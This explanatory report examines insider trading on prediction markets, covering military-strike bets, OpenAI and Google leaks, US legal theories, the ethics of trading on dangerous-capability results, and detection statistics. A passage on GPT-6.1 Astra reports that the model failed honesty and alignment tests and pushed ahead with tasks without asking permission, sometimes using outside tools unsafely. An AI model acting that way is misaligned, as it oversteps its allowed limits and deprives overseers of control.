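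The collective found a similar timing pattern across all military markets. In five of the six two-hour periods before a market closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers counted back from when Polymarket settled the market. That can be some time after the event, so a few of the winners may just have read the news quickly. Also, a market that closes early usually does so because the strike has happened, so every late bet on a strike in that market wins.

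Such knowledge is worth more when a contract covers only a few dates. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, a Yes contract for a specific day cost $0.10 on average, and one covering more than a week cost $0.43. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 on the first kind and about $1,325 on the second. The June version of the example contract is attractive to a press officer who knows the announcement date for the same reason.

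The Anti-Corruption Data Collective explains the military results by who decides the outcome. One person chooses a politician's words, perhaps only as he speaks, and millions of voters decide an election. A military strike is a group decision involving planners, pilots, lawyers and allies, who all learn something before the public does. An AI developer's announcement about a dangerous capability is the same sort of decision. But long-shot bets on all group decisions, including court rulings, appointments, interest rates and war, won only 27.6% of the time. That average includes the military bets, which won more often, so bets on the other group decisions must have won less often, at a rate close to that for elections. Group decision-making alone is evidently not enough to produce leaks on the military scale.

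The study has no separate figure for AI, but it ranks politics second, behind culture, among nine categories for the success of long shots. Long shots on technology must therefore have won less than 25% of the time. A few insiders could easily go unnoticed in that average, because the technology markets include many questions that no insider could answer.

### Copying the suspected insiders

In August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective published a second study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), which looked at accounts instead of markets. It covered 78,496 long shots placed by 12,355 accounts, in markets that settled up to 5 May 2026. The study sorts these accounts into 556 highly successful specialists, 3,278 large traders, 760 bots and 7,761 small accounts. The specialists, which the collective calls "orcas", bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their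 long shots. Of these specialists, 152 were active in military markets, and those 152 had won more than $8 million.

The researchers chose these accounts because they won, which partly explains their high win rate and their average return of 132%, compared with small average losses for the large traders and bots. Luck alone will produce some perfect records. If 1,000 people each place only one long shot with a 14% chance of winning, about 140 of them will have won every long shot they ever placed. In the first study, 11% of accounts in elections and similar markets won at least nine in ten of their long shots, compared with 18% in markets on group decisions. If luck produces the same 11% in every market, it explains about three-fifths of the successful accounts in the group-decision markets.

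The specialists also had features that did not come directly from the selection rule. According to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of them placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account. They staked more on each long shot than other traders did, and they were more likely to move their money through well-known exchanges and cash out into ordinary currency, which suggests that they were not regular cryptocurrency users. The 152 accounts are a good starting list for investigators, but they do not necessarily all belong to insiders, since someone who opens an account, makes one lucky bet and leaves would look much the same.

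The more important finding for information hazards is that, around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and bots piled into positions the specialists had already taken. Some bots are built to spot possible insiders and alert their owners. The collective's director, David Szakonyi, argues that if traders can see and respond to these bets in real time, military and intelligence agencies can too.

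Copying can make a small leak move the price much more. An employee who buys $500 of the example contract might move its price by a cent or two. If twenty bots then flag her new account as a likely insider's and buy as well, the price might reach $0.40, and people who never look at order flow will notice. The bots have added no information, and a manipulator may be able to trigger the same buying by imitating an insider's habits. The large traders and bots lost money on average, so copying is not a reliable way to make money. Some of them may have been reacting to the rising price, or to the same news, without identifying anyone.

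*Price as Focal Point* (2026) adds that automated trading systems now routinely use prediction market prices in their decisions. If a price jumps because of a government secret, those systems can spread the signal to other markets within moments. According to the paper, such a jump is dangerous partly because it is likely to be right.

### Bets on browsers and chatbots

AI companies have also had leaks, on a smaller scale. In early 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff about the firing in an internal message that mentioned Polymarket as an example. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Wired called it the first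 confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such bets.

The rest of the evidence about OpenAI is circumstantial. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It considered each account's age and trading history and the size of the bet. The positions were bets on when OpenAI would release products such as the video generator Sora and the language model GPT-5, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after the board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new account to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded from it again.

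The largest cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 accounts with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, takes this as a sign that the secret was getting out. He may well be right, but he counted only accounts that bet correctly, and the count would mean less if a similar number of new accounts had bet the other way. One person can also open many accounts, so all 13 could belong to a single employee.

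Traders made smaller sums on GPT-5.2. The Information reported that in the week before its release, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI did so on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. That averages a little over $3,000 each, which seems a poor reward for risking a job at OpenAI, so these traders may have been good at reading public hints. But people don't always weigh such risks sensibly, as the dismissal shows.

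Mitts and Ofir describe a trader who made even more, over $1 million, by predicting Google's Year in Search rankings, which the company compiles privately before publishing. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on measuring leakage, includes those trades among its documented cases of corporate insiders, along with early trading on the browser launch and on the release date of Google's model Gemini 3.0.

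Polymarket's management once treated such disclosures as a benefit. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, as saying in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". On the evidence so far, he was right about the incentive. But the information people have divulged about AI companies concerns when a product will appear, who will run the company or what the public has been searching for. A rival gains little from learning about a browser 40 hours early. The harm falls mainly on the traders who took the other side and on the employer whose trust the insider broke.

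### What the Astra markets could reveal

Trading on a model's release date might still reveal something about its safety. If a developer's staff know that a model has failed its safety tests, they can bet against an early release, and outsiders can infer from the falling price that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's Astra models, which appeared in the autumn of 2026, are the best available test of this.

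OpenAI disclosed Astra on 1 August. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. About a week later, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) gave a 13% chance of a public release by the end of August and a 78% chance by the end of September. Its trading volume had reached $161,418, around six times the volume of Kalshi's safety-pause contract over fourteen months.

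On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. This is the closest event on record to the one in the example contract. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) tracked bids on Kalshi for a contract on Astra's release before 18 September. They rose from $0.73 on Monday 31 August to $0.82 on Tuesday evening, after the announcement, and to $0.93 by Wednesday morning. Traders apparently took the news to mean that Astra was cleared for launch, because OpenAI had also said its safeguards were sufficient and the model would be available soon.

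This makes release dates a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. A company with evidence that its model is good at hacking may delay the release to build safeguards. If the safeguards are ready, the same evidence can suggest that the release is close. An outsider who saw the price rise in late August could not have told whether an insider knew that Astra had crossed the threshold, knew that it hadn't, or knew only that the launch team had booked a date.

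The strangest trading came on 2 September, in a separate Kalshi contract on whether OpenAI would release a model called GPT-6 or higher before 1 October. OpenAI had never publicly used that name for Astra. The contract traded as low as $0.17 that morning, then jumped at lunchtime to between $0.83 and $0.85. Between noon and one o'clock, 22,795 contracts changed hands. Hari could find no public statement that explained the jump. He also consulted a panel of six AI models without showing them the prices, and their estimate of the name's probability was 39%. The next day OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

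Somebody may have known the name, which by then must have been familiar to the people preparing the launch. Buying 10,000 contracts at $0.20 would have cost $2,000, plus about $112 in fees, and paid $10,000. But the price had also fallen from $0.61 to $0.17 earlier the same day, again without news, and that move was wrong. Some of the lunchtime buyers were closing out bets against the name, since the number of outstanding contracts fell during the surge. A reader who took every sudden move for a leak would have been right about the name that afternoon, but only after being misled by the morning's fall.

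On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, after it failed safety tests. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these included tests for honesty. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. She also said it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

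Polymarket had a suitable contract, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), which opened on 4 September. Soon afterwards it showed a 29% chance of a release by 31 October and a 74% chance by 31 December. Only $1 had been traded by then, so those prices were little more than placeholders, and they cannot show whether the price for a release by 31 October fell before the Journal's story. Polymarket's public trading records could settle the question, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of them. The case is therefore not evidence that the failure leaked or that OpenAI kept it secret.

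Anyone who does the analysis will need to read the contract's rules closely. Any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher counts, so an employee who knew that 6.1 had failed could still have lost a bet against a release by December if OpenAI released a better version in time. The October contract was safer for her but less lucrative. At a price of $0.29, a bet against release costs $0.71 and gains $0.29, a return of about 41%, while the example contract at $0.10 returns 900% to someone who knows that the answer is Yes. The return on the October bet was lower because traders already doubted that the model would arrive that month.

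A similar name could also have misled traders. At about the time of the Journal's report, OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not count under the Astra contract. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026) notes that the model replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. An employee's friend who had overheard that "6.1" was coming on 29 September might have bought Yes, pushing the price up while better-informed colleagues had reason to push it down.

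Even if the October price had clearly fallen, outsiders would have learned only that the release was less likely. Companies also delay models because they are short of computing power or because a competitor has just launched something better. Outsiders would have needed a contract on the test results, or an employee willing to talk, to learn that the cause was safety and that the problem was honesty rather than hacking.

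### Who would know about a biological threshold

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a prediction market leaking a dangerous AI capability. The known and suspected leaks from AI companies concern products, people and dates. One reason is probably that traders bet far more money on other subjects. Journalists had noticed suspicious bets in markets on the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, and by Nechepurenko's count, traders put more than $832 million through those markets. Contracts on capability thresholds are few and mostly use play money. An insider who traded on one might also go unnoticed, since a small bet in a quiet market looks like any other.

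The supply of potential insiders is not the obstacle. In the running example, the following people could know something before the public does.

| Who | What they could learn early |
|---|---|
| Staff who run the biological tests, and outside experts who grade them | The scores, perhaps weeks before anyone decides what they mean |
| Executives, board members and safety advisers | Whether the company will declare that the model has crossed the threshold |
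| Engineers who install the stronger safeguards | That the company expects a crossing, or wants to be ready for one |
| Lawyers, press officers and journalists briefed in advance | The wording of the announcement and its date |
| Officials, legislators and business partners | The outline of the result, often without a date |
| Relatives, friends and housemates of all these people | Whatever somebody lets slip |

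The Astra release shows how widely knowledge of a model can spread before its developer announces it. Altman demonstrated the model to policymakers in Washington on 29 July, three days before OpenAI disclosed it to the public, and met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno. Within two days, and with no help from a market, The Information had reported the demonstration and added that OpenAI had not settled on a name.

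The more insiders there are, the more likely it is that one will trade on what they know, even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The chance that at least one trades is about 5% with 50 insiders and about 18% with 200. These estimates hold only if insiders act independently, and colleagues who talk to each other about easy money may not. Some officers seem to have traded on their knowledge of military strikes, in much deeper markets and despite criminal penalties.

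A military strike, however, is public once it happens, so the contract pays and the officer who traded on the plan only had to know the date. A laboratory technician who sees a model pass a biological test can't be sure a trade will pay, because her employer might repeat the test, dispute the result or wait until July to announce it. She would do better with a contract on the capability itself, if one existed that traded for real money and had an independent body to publish the result.

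## Whether insiders should be allowed to trade on dangerous knowledge

A technician who bought such a contract would betray her employer, take money from strangers and perhaps warn the public. In his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*, the law professor Henry Manne defended insider trading in shares, partly as a way for companies to reward the people who create value. Robin Hanson, who designed the subsidised market maker described earlier, has argued that prediction markets have even more reason to welcome insiders, since people run them to get accurate prices.

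### The case for letting them trade

Defenders of insider trading claim that it makes prices accurate, that accurate prices help everyone, and that traders who lose to insiders accepted the risk. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, accept most of this argument for prediction markets. A share still finances a company when its price is slightly wrong, but the price of an event contract is the only useful thing its market produces. The contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from about 2% to more than 70% in the hours before the announcement. Macey and Enriques regard that as the system working properly, and think any fault lay with the Norwegian institution that failed to keep its secret.

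Their own evidence suggests that insider trading is a small problem, but also that most forecasts would be nearly as good without it. They rely on a study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung. It credits much of the accuracy to about 3% of accounts, whose owners are good at analysing public information. It flagged only 967 of 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, and found their activity in 6% of markets.

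Contracts on dangerous capabilities may be an exception, because outsiders have so little to analyse. But even there, an insider can profit without giving the public a better forecast. The account that profited from betting on Maduro's removal paid about 7.4 cents per contract on average, apparently without moving the price noticeably, so the public got almost no warning.

When prices become accurate, people who never trade can use them for free. Macey and Enriques call this a real but modest public good.

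Manne pointed out that many of the people who lose to insiders would have traded anyway. Someone who had already decided to sell the example contract at $0.10 does better if an insider's purchases have raised the price to $0.14. Nobody has to trade event contracts to save for retirement. A hobbyist who stops because the other traders are too well informed loses some entertainment, and Macey and Enriques would address this by telling customers what sort of market they are entering. Consent is clearest in Hanson's subsidised markets, because the sponsor expects to lose money.

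### Strangers' money and employers' secrets

Manne's argument leaves out the people who trade only because the insider has moved the price. A trader who thinks 10% is about right may see a price of $0.14, sell, and lose $0.86 when the announcement comes. Every dollar the insider makes comes from a trader like this. Mitts and Ofir estimate that suspicious traders on Polymarket made $143 million over two years, and they call the transfer from ordinary users regressive. Some of that money surely went to people who were just skilful or lucky.

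The platforms' own rules also weaken the claim that losers consented. Early in 2026 the two largest platforms barred customers from trading contracts tied to their own employers. A customer who reads that rule can reasonably assume that the person on the other side of the example contract does not work for the developer, so her consent to losing to a better analyst hardly extends to losing to someone who has seen the test results.

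The employer objects that it owns the information. Companies spend money to produce information and often need to keep it secret for a while. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case of the 1960s, insiders who knew about a huge ore discovery bought the company's shares. Their purchases might have alerted landowners before the company had finished buying the land. Purchases of the example contract could also alert a rival developer to an unreleased result. Trading can distort an employee's work too, because a tester who profits from knowing a result first has a reason to delay reporting it until she has finished buying.

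However, an owner of information can waive its rights. Macey and Enriques would generally let a firm decide by contract who may trade on its information. A developer that wanted to know what its engineers really believed about a model could invite them to bet.

### Why accuracy increases the danger

Suppose the developer sponsors a public market in the example contract, invites its staff to trade, and has every other participant sign a statement accepting that insiders will win. Nobody has cheated the other traders, but a hostile government that reads the price still learns what the company's staff know, and the people that government might harm never agreed to the arrangement.

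This harm grows as the price becomes more accurate, whereas the harm to each new trader shrinks. In the earlier calculation with one insider among every five customers, five purchases in a row raised the price from $0.10 to about $0.46, and a sixth would raise it to $0.56. If the announcement comes, the first seller loses $0.86 and the sixth only $0.44. But if the hostile government would start its own weapons programme once it thought an announcement more likely than not, it would do so only after the sixth purchase. If the insider's employer had not agreed to the trading, the breach of duty would have been complete with the first purchase, whatever happened to the price afterwards.

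The usual ways of improving a market therefore don't help here, because better-calibrated prices make customers less likely to overpay but also make the hostile government more confident.

Defenders see the same price, so a public-health agency with the same threshold would also act after the sixth purchase. Whether the leak does more good than harm depends on who can make better use of a bare probability and on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. If the developer was going to announce the result in a fortnight, the rival gains a fortnight. A few hours' warning of a military raid can get soldiers killed, and the public can do almost nothing useful with it. The public has much more to gain from a leak when a company means to hide a danger for a year.

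Macey and Enriques partly accept this. They want regulators to stop treating leakage as a separate reason to reject a contract, except when the event creates "extraordinary disclosure harms" or when the people with the information also control the outcome. A contract on a biological threshold seems an obvious candidate for the exception. They also argue that the Texas Gulf Sulphur problem has no real counterpart in prediction markets outside contracts on corporate events. But a secret raid depends on surprise at least as much as a land purchase does, and a developer's announcement about its own model is a corporate event.

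### What US law forbids

US law does not ban trading merely because one side knows more. Some early judges wanted all investors to have roughly equal access to information, but the Supreme Court rejected that idea in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Liability now depends on whether the trader has broken a duty, and the courts recognise two kinds of duty.

Under the classical theory of insider trading, a corporate insider breaches a duty to the company's shareholders by trading its shares with them on secret information. The misappropriation theory covers people who owe a duty to the source of the information but not to the other trader. The Supreme Court adopted it in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury, bought Pillsbury shares and options. The court held that he had defrauded his firm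 and its client by secretly using information entrusted to him, even though he owed no duty to the sellers.

An engineer who buys the example contract is in a similar position to O'Hagan's. The seller is a stranger to her, so the classical theory doesn't fit, but her employer trusted her with the results. However, O'Hagan traded securities. Mitts and Ofir argue that most contracts on geopolitical or economic events are probably not securities, which would put them outside the anti-fraud provisions of securities law.

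The CFTC adopted its own version, Rule 180.1, in 2011 and modelled it on the main securities rule. The rule bans fraud in connection with futures, swaps and similar contracts, and covers trading on information in breach of a duty of trust. The CFTC said at the time that it would not require traders to have equal information. So if the rule applies to the contract, the engineer who trades on the test results breaks it, but an outsider who works only from published papers does not.

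Whether the rule applies may depend on whether an event contract is a swap. The statute's definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out based on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". WilmerHale's *CFTC Files Amicus Brief Urging Exclusive Federal Jurisdiction of Event Contracts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, in a case about sports contracts in Nevada, the CFTC told a federal appeals court that event contracts are swaps and that it alone has jurisdiction over them. *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts of one firm, Novig, are not swaps. The example contract looks easier to classify as a swap than a contract on a football match, because crossing a danger threshold can affect when a company sells its product and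 to whom.

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, but only if the stolen information is property. The federal appeals court that covers New York held in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) that confidential government information about what an agency will decide and when does not qualify. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the same court held that a company's confidential information qualifies only if it has commercial value to the company. A developer's unreleased test results probably qualify, but this is less clear for a result that is valuable to the company only because nobody else knows about it.

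Macey and Enriques think these laws are enough, with small changes. Mitts and Ofir want the CFTC to write a rule confirming that Rule 180.1 covers the duties of confidentiality that soldiers, officials and employees owe. They doubt that a bill in Congress to stop federal officials and staff from trading on secrets would have prevented most of the cases they studied, and the bill would not apply to an engineer at an AI company.

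### The soldier and the search engineer

Two prosecutions are now testing these theories, and neither had produced a verdict by early December 2026. One is against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the special forces master sergeant charged in April over the Venezuela raid. Prosecutors allege that he helped plan the operation, signed nondisclosure agreements about it as late as 8 December 2025, and opened the Burdensome-Mix account on 26 December. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), he allegedly placed 13 bets over the next week that Maduro would lose power and that US forces would be in Venezuela by the end of January. Prosecutors say he staked $33,934, made more than $400,000 (Mitts and Ofir's figure is about $485,000), and then asked Polymarket to delete the account.

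Van Dyke pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Government, *Soldier Pleads Not Guilty to Insider Trading on Maduro Raid*, 2026). His lawyers say that the contracts were bets rather than swaps, that government secrets are not property under the wire fraud law, and that anyone could have drawn the same conclusions from public information. In August the judge, Margaret Garnett, let the CFTC file a brief opposing his request to dismiss the case (Law360, *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*). Prosecutors argued in the autumn that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and therefore swaps (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026).

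Garnett refused to dismiss the charges but left the question about swaps for the trial, where the answer could decide three of the five counts. Jury selection began on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), which the site produced with AI tools from other outlets' reporting.

Van Dyke's lawyer argued that his client had kept his nondisclosure agreements because he never told anyone about the raid. Garnett ruled that the lawyers could not present this to the jury as a defence, at least unless Van Dyke testifies. Under the misappropriation theory, using the secret is itself the wrong, so an engineer at an AI company who trades on a secret without telling anyone could still be liable.

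The second defendant is Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer who worked for Google in Switzerland. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he looked up confidential search data in an internal tool that carried a "Google Confidential" banner. Prosecutors say he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket contracts related to the data between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. They charged him in May with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC brought a civil case the same day. His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). No ruling appears to have been published by early December.

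If the allegations are true, a hint about the raid could have led to the deaths of members of Van Dyke's own unit, while an early hint about Google's most popular searches endangered nobody. Yet both men face wire fraud charges with the same maximum sentence of 20 years, because the offence is taking valuable information by deception, whether or not the information is dangerous. Governments can add other charges when the secret is classified. Israeli prosecutors' case against the reservist and the civilian included security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice. An AI developer's biological test results would not usually be classified, so an employee who traded on them might face much the same charges as someone who had bet on search rankings.

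### What employers and exchanges forbid

Much of what is publicly known about AI companies' rules for staff comes from cases where someone allegedly broke them. Google had Spagnuolo certify that he understood several of its confidentiality and ethics policies. OpenAI dismissed an employee over prediction markets, which shows that it also treats such trading as misconduct.

An exchange can enforce a ban on a company's employees much more easily than the company can enforce a confidentiality policy, because the exchange only has to show where the trader works, while the company has to show that she used a secret. But the ban also stops a cook in the company canteen from betting on a hunch, and it would not stop the engineer's housemate unless the exchange worded it more broadly. Given Van Dyke's argument, companies should probably also mention trading explicitly in their policies, since an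 employee might otherwise think that a promise not to disclose secrets leaves her free to bet on them.

Macey and Enriques would vary the rules according to the kind of contract.

| Contract | Example | Rule they favour |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that no trader can control | A national election or the path of a hurricane | Informed people may trade unless they break a duty |
| A corporate event | A merger of SpaceX and Tesla | Regulators may need to watch trades as closely as trades in the companies' shares |
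| An act or statement that one person or a small group controls | The words a chief executive uses on an earnings call | Exchanges should normally refuse to list it |
| A small group's decision that businesses need to insure against | The Federal Reserve's interest rates | Exchanges may list it |

The example contract belongs in both the second and third rows, because a few executives decide whether and when to make the announcement. It may also fall under the exception for extraordinary disclosure harms. So although Macey and Enriques defend informed trading in general, their scheme would probably keep this contract off the exchanges.

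### Trading on a danger the company hides

The case for letting insiders trade is strongest when the employer doesn't deserve its secrecy. Suppose tests show that a model gives serious help with biological weapons, and the executives decide to release it without disclosing the results. An employee who moved a market price by trading on those results would be breaking her duty to people who are endangering everyone else. A forum post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, argues that markets could keep the public and policymakers informed about what is happening inside AI labs, and suggests subsidising the most important ones. It acknowledges that dangerous information might leak, and that people might behave differently if they expected leaks. For example, a company could stop running tests if it didn't want a market to reveal the results.

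In this case the example contract would mislead outsiders. It pays only if the company makes an announcement, and this employee knows the company plans to keep quiet. She makes money by betting against an announcement, which pushes the price from $0.10 towards zero. Outsiders would take the falling price as a sign that the model is safe.

Even a contract on the capability itself might not reveal much. Suppose such a contract also trades at $0.10. The insider is sure the model is dangerous but sees only a 30% chance that anybody will confirm it before the contract expires. Under Hanson's rule, she has reason to move the price only to $0.30, the same price the outside researcher in the earlier example reached after reading some public reports. Observers could not tell from the price whether the trader knew the model was dangerous or only suspected it.

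If she went to a regulator or legislator instead, she could hand over the test results, explain what they mean, and leave out details that would help an attacker. She could also choose someone with the power to delay the release. A careless whistleblower could publish a great deal of biology that a market price would not reveal. But everyone sees a price at the same time, including people who might use the model to build a weapon, so the regulator gets no head start.

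An insider who trades on a secret earns more if everyone else remains ignorant until she has finished buying. US financial regulators instead pay people to report what they know. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission give qualifying whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties they collect in cases worth more than $1 million. This system needs no public market price, but it rewards an employee who reports a danger only if her company has broken a law that those agencies enforce.

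A market can combine employees' evidence when no single employee knows enough to blow the whistle. Suppose five people in different teams each have a clue that multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Alone, each would raise her estimate from 10% to about 14%, and few people would risk a career on that. If all five trade and their clues are independent, the price reaches about 46%, which is high enough to warrant concern. If they all heard the same rumour, the price should have stayed near 14%. An inspector who interviewed the five in confidence could combine the same clues and also ask whether they came from the same source.

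Fear of retaliation is a weaker reason to prefer trading. The employee may feel safer trading anonymously than testifying by name, but she would leave a record of her trades and risk prosecution as well as her job. Liability under Rule 180.1 depends on deception and breach of duty, so a benefit to the public would not obviously protect her.

The remaining case is the employee who has reported the danger to the right people and heard nothing. If her trades made the market price jump to $0.30, embarrassed officials might reopen her file. A journalist with the same documents could also embarrass them into reopening it, and could publish her reasons for concern.

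## How suspicious trading is detected, and how reliable the methods are

Rules against insider trading achieve little unless somebody can find the insiders. Most researchers who look for them use Polymarket, because its trading records are public. Some examine each account's position in each market, others examine an account's whole history, and others look only at the price. All of these methods identify unusual behaviour, but investigators need evidence from outside the market, such as an employer's files, to prove what a trader knew.

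### Five signals

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 accounts, covering February 2024 to February 2026. They treat each pairing of an account with a market as a separate case, since someone may have a secret about one event and know nothing about the rest. Each pairing's score combines five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
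- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how much profit it made
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how one-sided the trader's position was

An engineer who normally bets $20 on football but puts $2,000 on Yes in the example contract the night before the announcement would score highly on all five, and so would a gambler who had just been paid and made the same bet on a lucky guess.

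The screen flagged 210,718 pairings, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in profit that Mitts and Ofir consider anomalous. The average profit was about $680 per pairing, so most made far less than the six-figure wins on Iran. The study also flagged an average of more than four markets per account. An insider may use one secret to trade in several related contracts, but few people have inside information on four separate subjects, so many of the flags probably have other explanations.

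Mitts and Ofir think the true profit is almost certainly higher than their total, because their screen covers only purchases, leaves out small ones and misses people who bet modestly to avoid notice. The screen does miss some insiders, but the total could still be too high if much of the flagged profit came from luck or honest research.

Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test to compare the win rate with chance. In this kind of test, the researcher shuffles the data at random, for example by reassigning outcomes among the bets, which breaks any real link between who bet and what happened. She calculates the win rate in the shuffled data, repeats this thousands of times, and compares the real win rate with the shuffled ones. The win rate Mitts and Ofir found was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce.

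That figure depends heavily on the number of bets. If 210,718 independent bets each had an even chance of winning, the standard deviation of the overall win rate would be only 0.11 percentage points, and a win rate of 57% would be more than 60 standard deviations above 50%. The bets are also not independent, because one air strike can settle hundreds of them at once. A shuffle that ignores this underestimates how much the win rate varies by chance.

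Using profit as a signal is a bigger problem, because a losing bet makes no profit. Suppose nobody has inside information, and half of all large, late, one-sided bets win. If the screen flags 7% of the winners and 3% of the losers, 70% of the flagged bets will be winners. Flagging winners a little over twice as often as losers could therefore produce the entire 69.9% win rate without any insider trading. A permutation test can correct for this if the researcher reruns the whole screen on each shuffled dataset, so that winners there are favoured in the same way. If she shuffles only the bets already flagged, she will mistake this bias for evidence of insider trading. A cleaner check would be to flag bets using only the other four signals and then see how often they won.

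A win rate is also hard to interpret without the price, since people who buy at $0.70 should win 70% of the time. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective avoided this problem by counting only long-shot bets.

In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen". He also counts traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election as informed. By that standard, an outsider who bought the example contract after weeks of studying the developer's technical reports would be informed too, and a screen cannot distinguish her from the engineer.

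### Ten thousand replays

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, whose study Macey and Enriques relied on, look at whole accounts and try to separate skill from luck. Their sign-randomization test, which Nechepurenko describes in detail, replays an account's trades 10,000 times. Each replay keeps the events, contracts, bet sizes, prices and times the same but randomly chooses, for each event, whether the account bought or sold. If fewer than 5% of the replays make as much money as the real account did, the account counts as skilled.

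A trader who bet the same amount at $0.50 on each of ten events and won nine counts as skilled, because random choices would do at least as well only about 1.1% of the time. With eight wins she would not, because random choices would do at least that well 5.5% of the time.

About 3% of accounts passed. A 5% cutoff always lets some accounts pass by luck, so better evidence of skill is that 44% of the skilled accounts passed again on a separate set of events, compared with only about 10% of skilled managers in earlier research on mutual funds. Ranking accounts by profit alone is a poorer guide. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), another study of Polymarket, found that high past profits do not necessarily lead to a lasting advantage.

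The skill does not require secret information. Sport and cryptocurrency account for more than half of the trading in the sample, and a bettor who reads injury reports quickly can pass the same test as an officer with classified plans. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, by one of the study's co-authors, reports that a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets were right 78% of the time and Wall Street analysts 62%. Either better analysis or tips from finance departments could explain that gap.

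The test also cannot detect someone who trades on a single secret. If an account has only one event, each replay produces either the real profit or an equal loss, so about half the replays do as well as the real trade. This holds even if the trader bought at $0.10, a price that implied a one-in-ten chance of winning. The researchers therefore limit their main analysis to accounts with at least ten events. Their baseline classification labels three suspicious accounts from the Maduro market as lucky winners.

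A separate rule flags accounts that opened in the week before an event, traded only on that event, staked and made at least $1,000, and then stopped trading. In the April 2026 draft that Nechepurenko describes, the rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of about $2,760. Macey and Enriques cite 967 accounts from the same study, perhaps because the rule or the sample changed between drafts.

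The rule did well in the one case with strong outside evidence. One of the three Maduro accounts made $409,882, and prosecutors say Van Dyke made about $409,881. Nobody has published a check of how many of the other flags are right. Nechepurenko points out that the rule would also catch newcomers drawn in by a famous event, people collecting sign-up promotions, and traders who open separate accounts for privacy. The flagged accounts' purchases predicted which way markets would settle, but this was partly because the rule selected only accounts that made money.

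### How far the price moved before the news

Nechepurenko's information leakage score, the measure of early price movement described earlier, uses no data about individual accounts. Its first version did not work for contracts with deadlines, those of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve questions of this form.

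That percentage comes from an inventory of eight episodes and 32 markets, and it would be more informative if we also knew what share of all political contracts have deadlines. But it fits the earlier example of the press officer, whose knowledge of the date was worth so much on the June contract.

Deadlines complicate the score because a contract loses value as time runs out. In the earlier example, the price should fall from $0.10 to about $0.017 by the time 30 days are left. If insiders then push it up to $0.06 just before the announcement, the price more than triples, but the score is (0.06 − 0.10)/0.90, or about −4%, as if the market had moved the wrong way. An adjusted version subtracts the price expected from the passage of time alone, instead of the original $0.10, which gives (0.06 − 0.017)/0.90, or about 5%.

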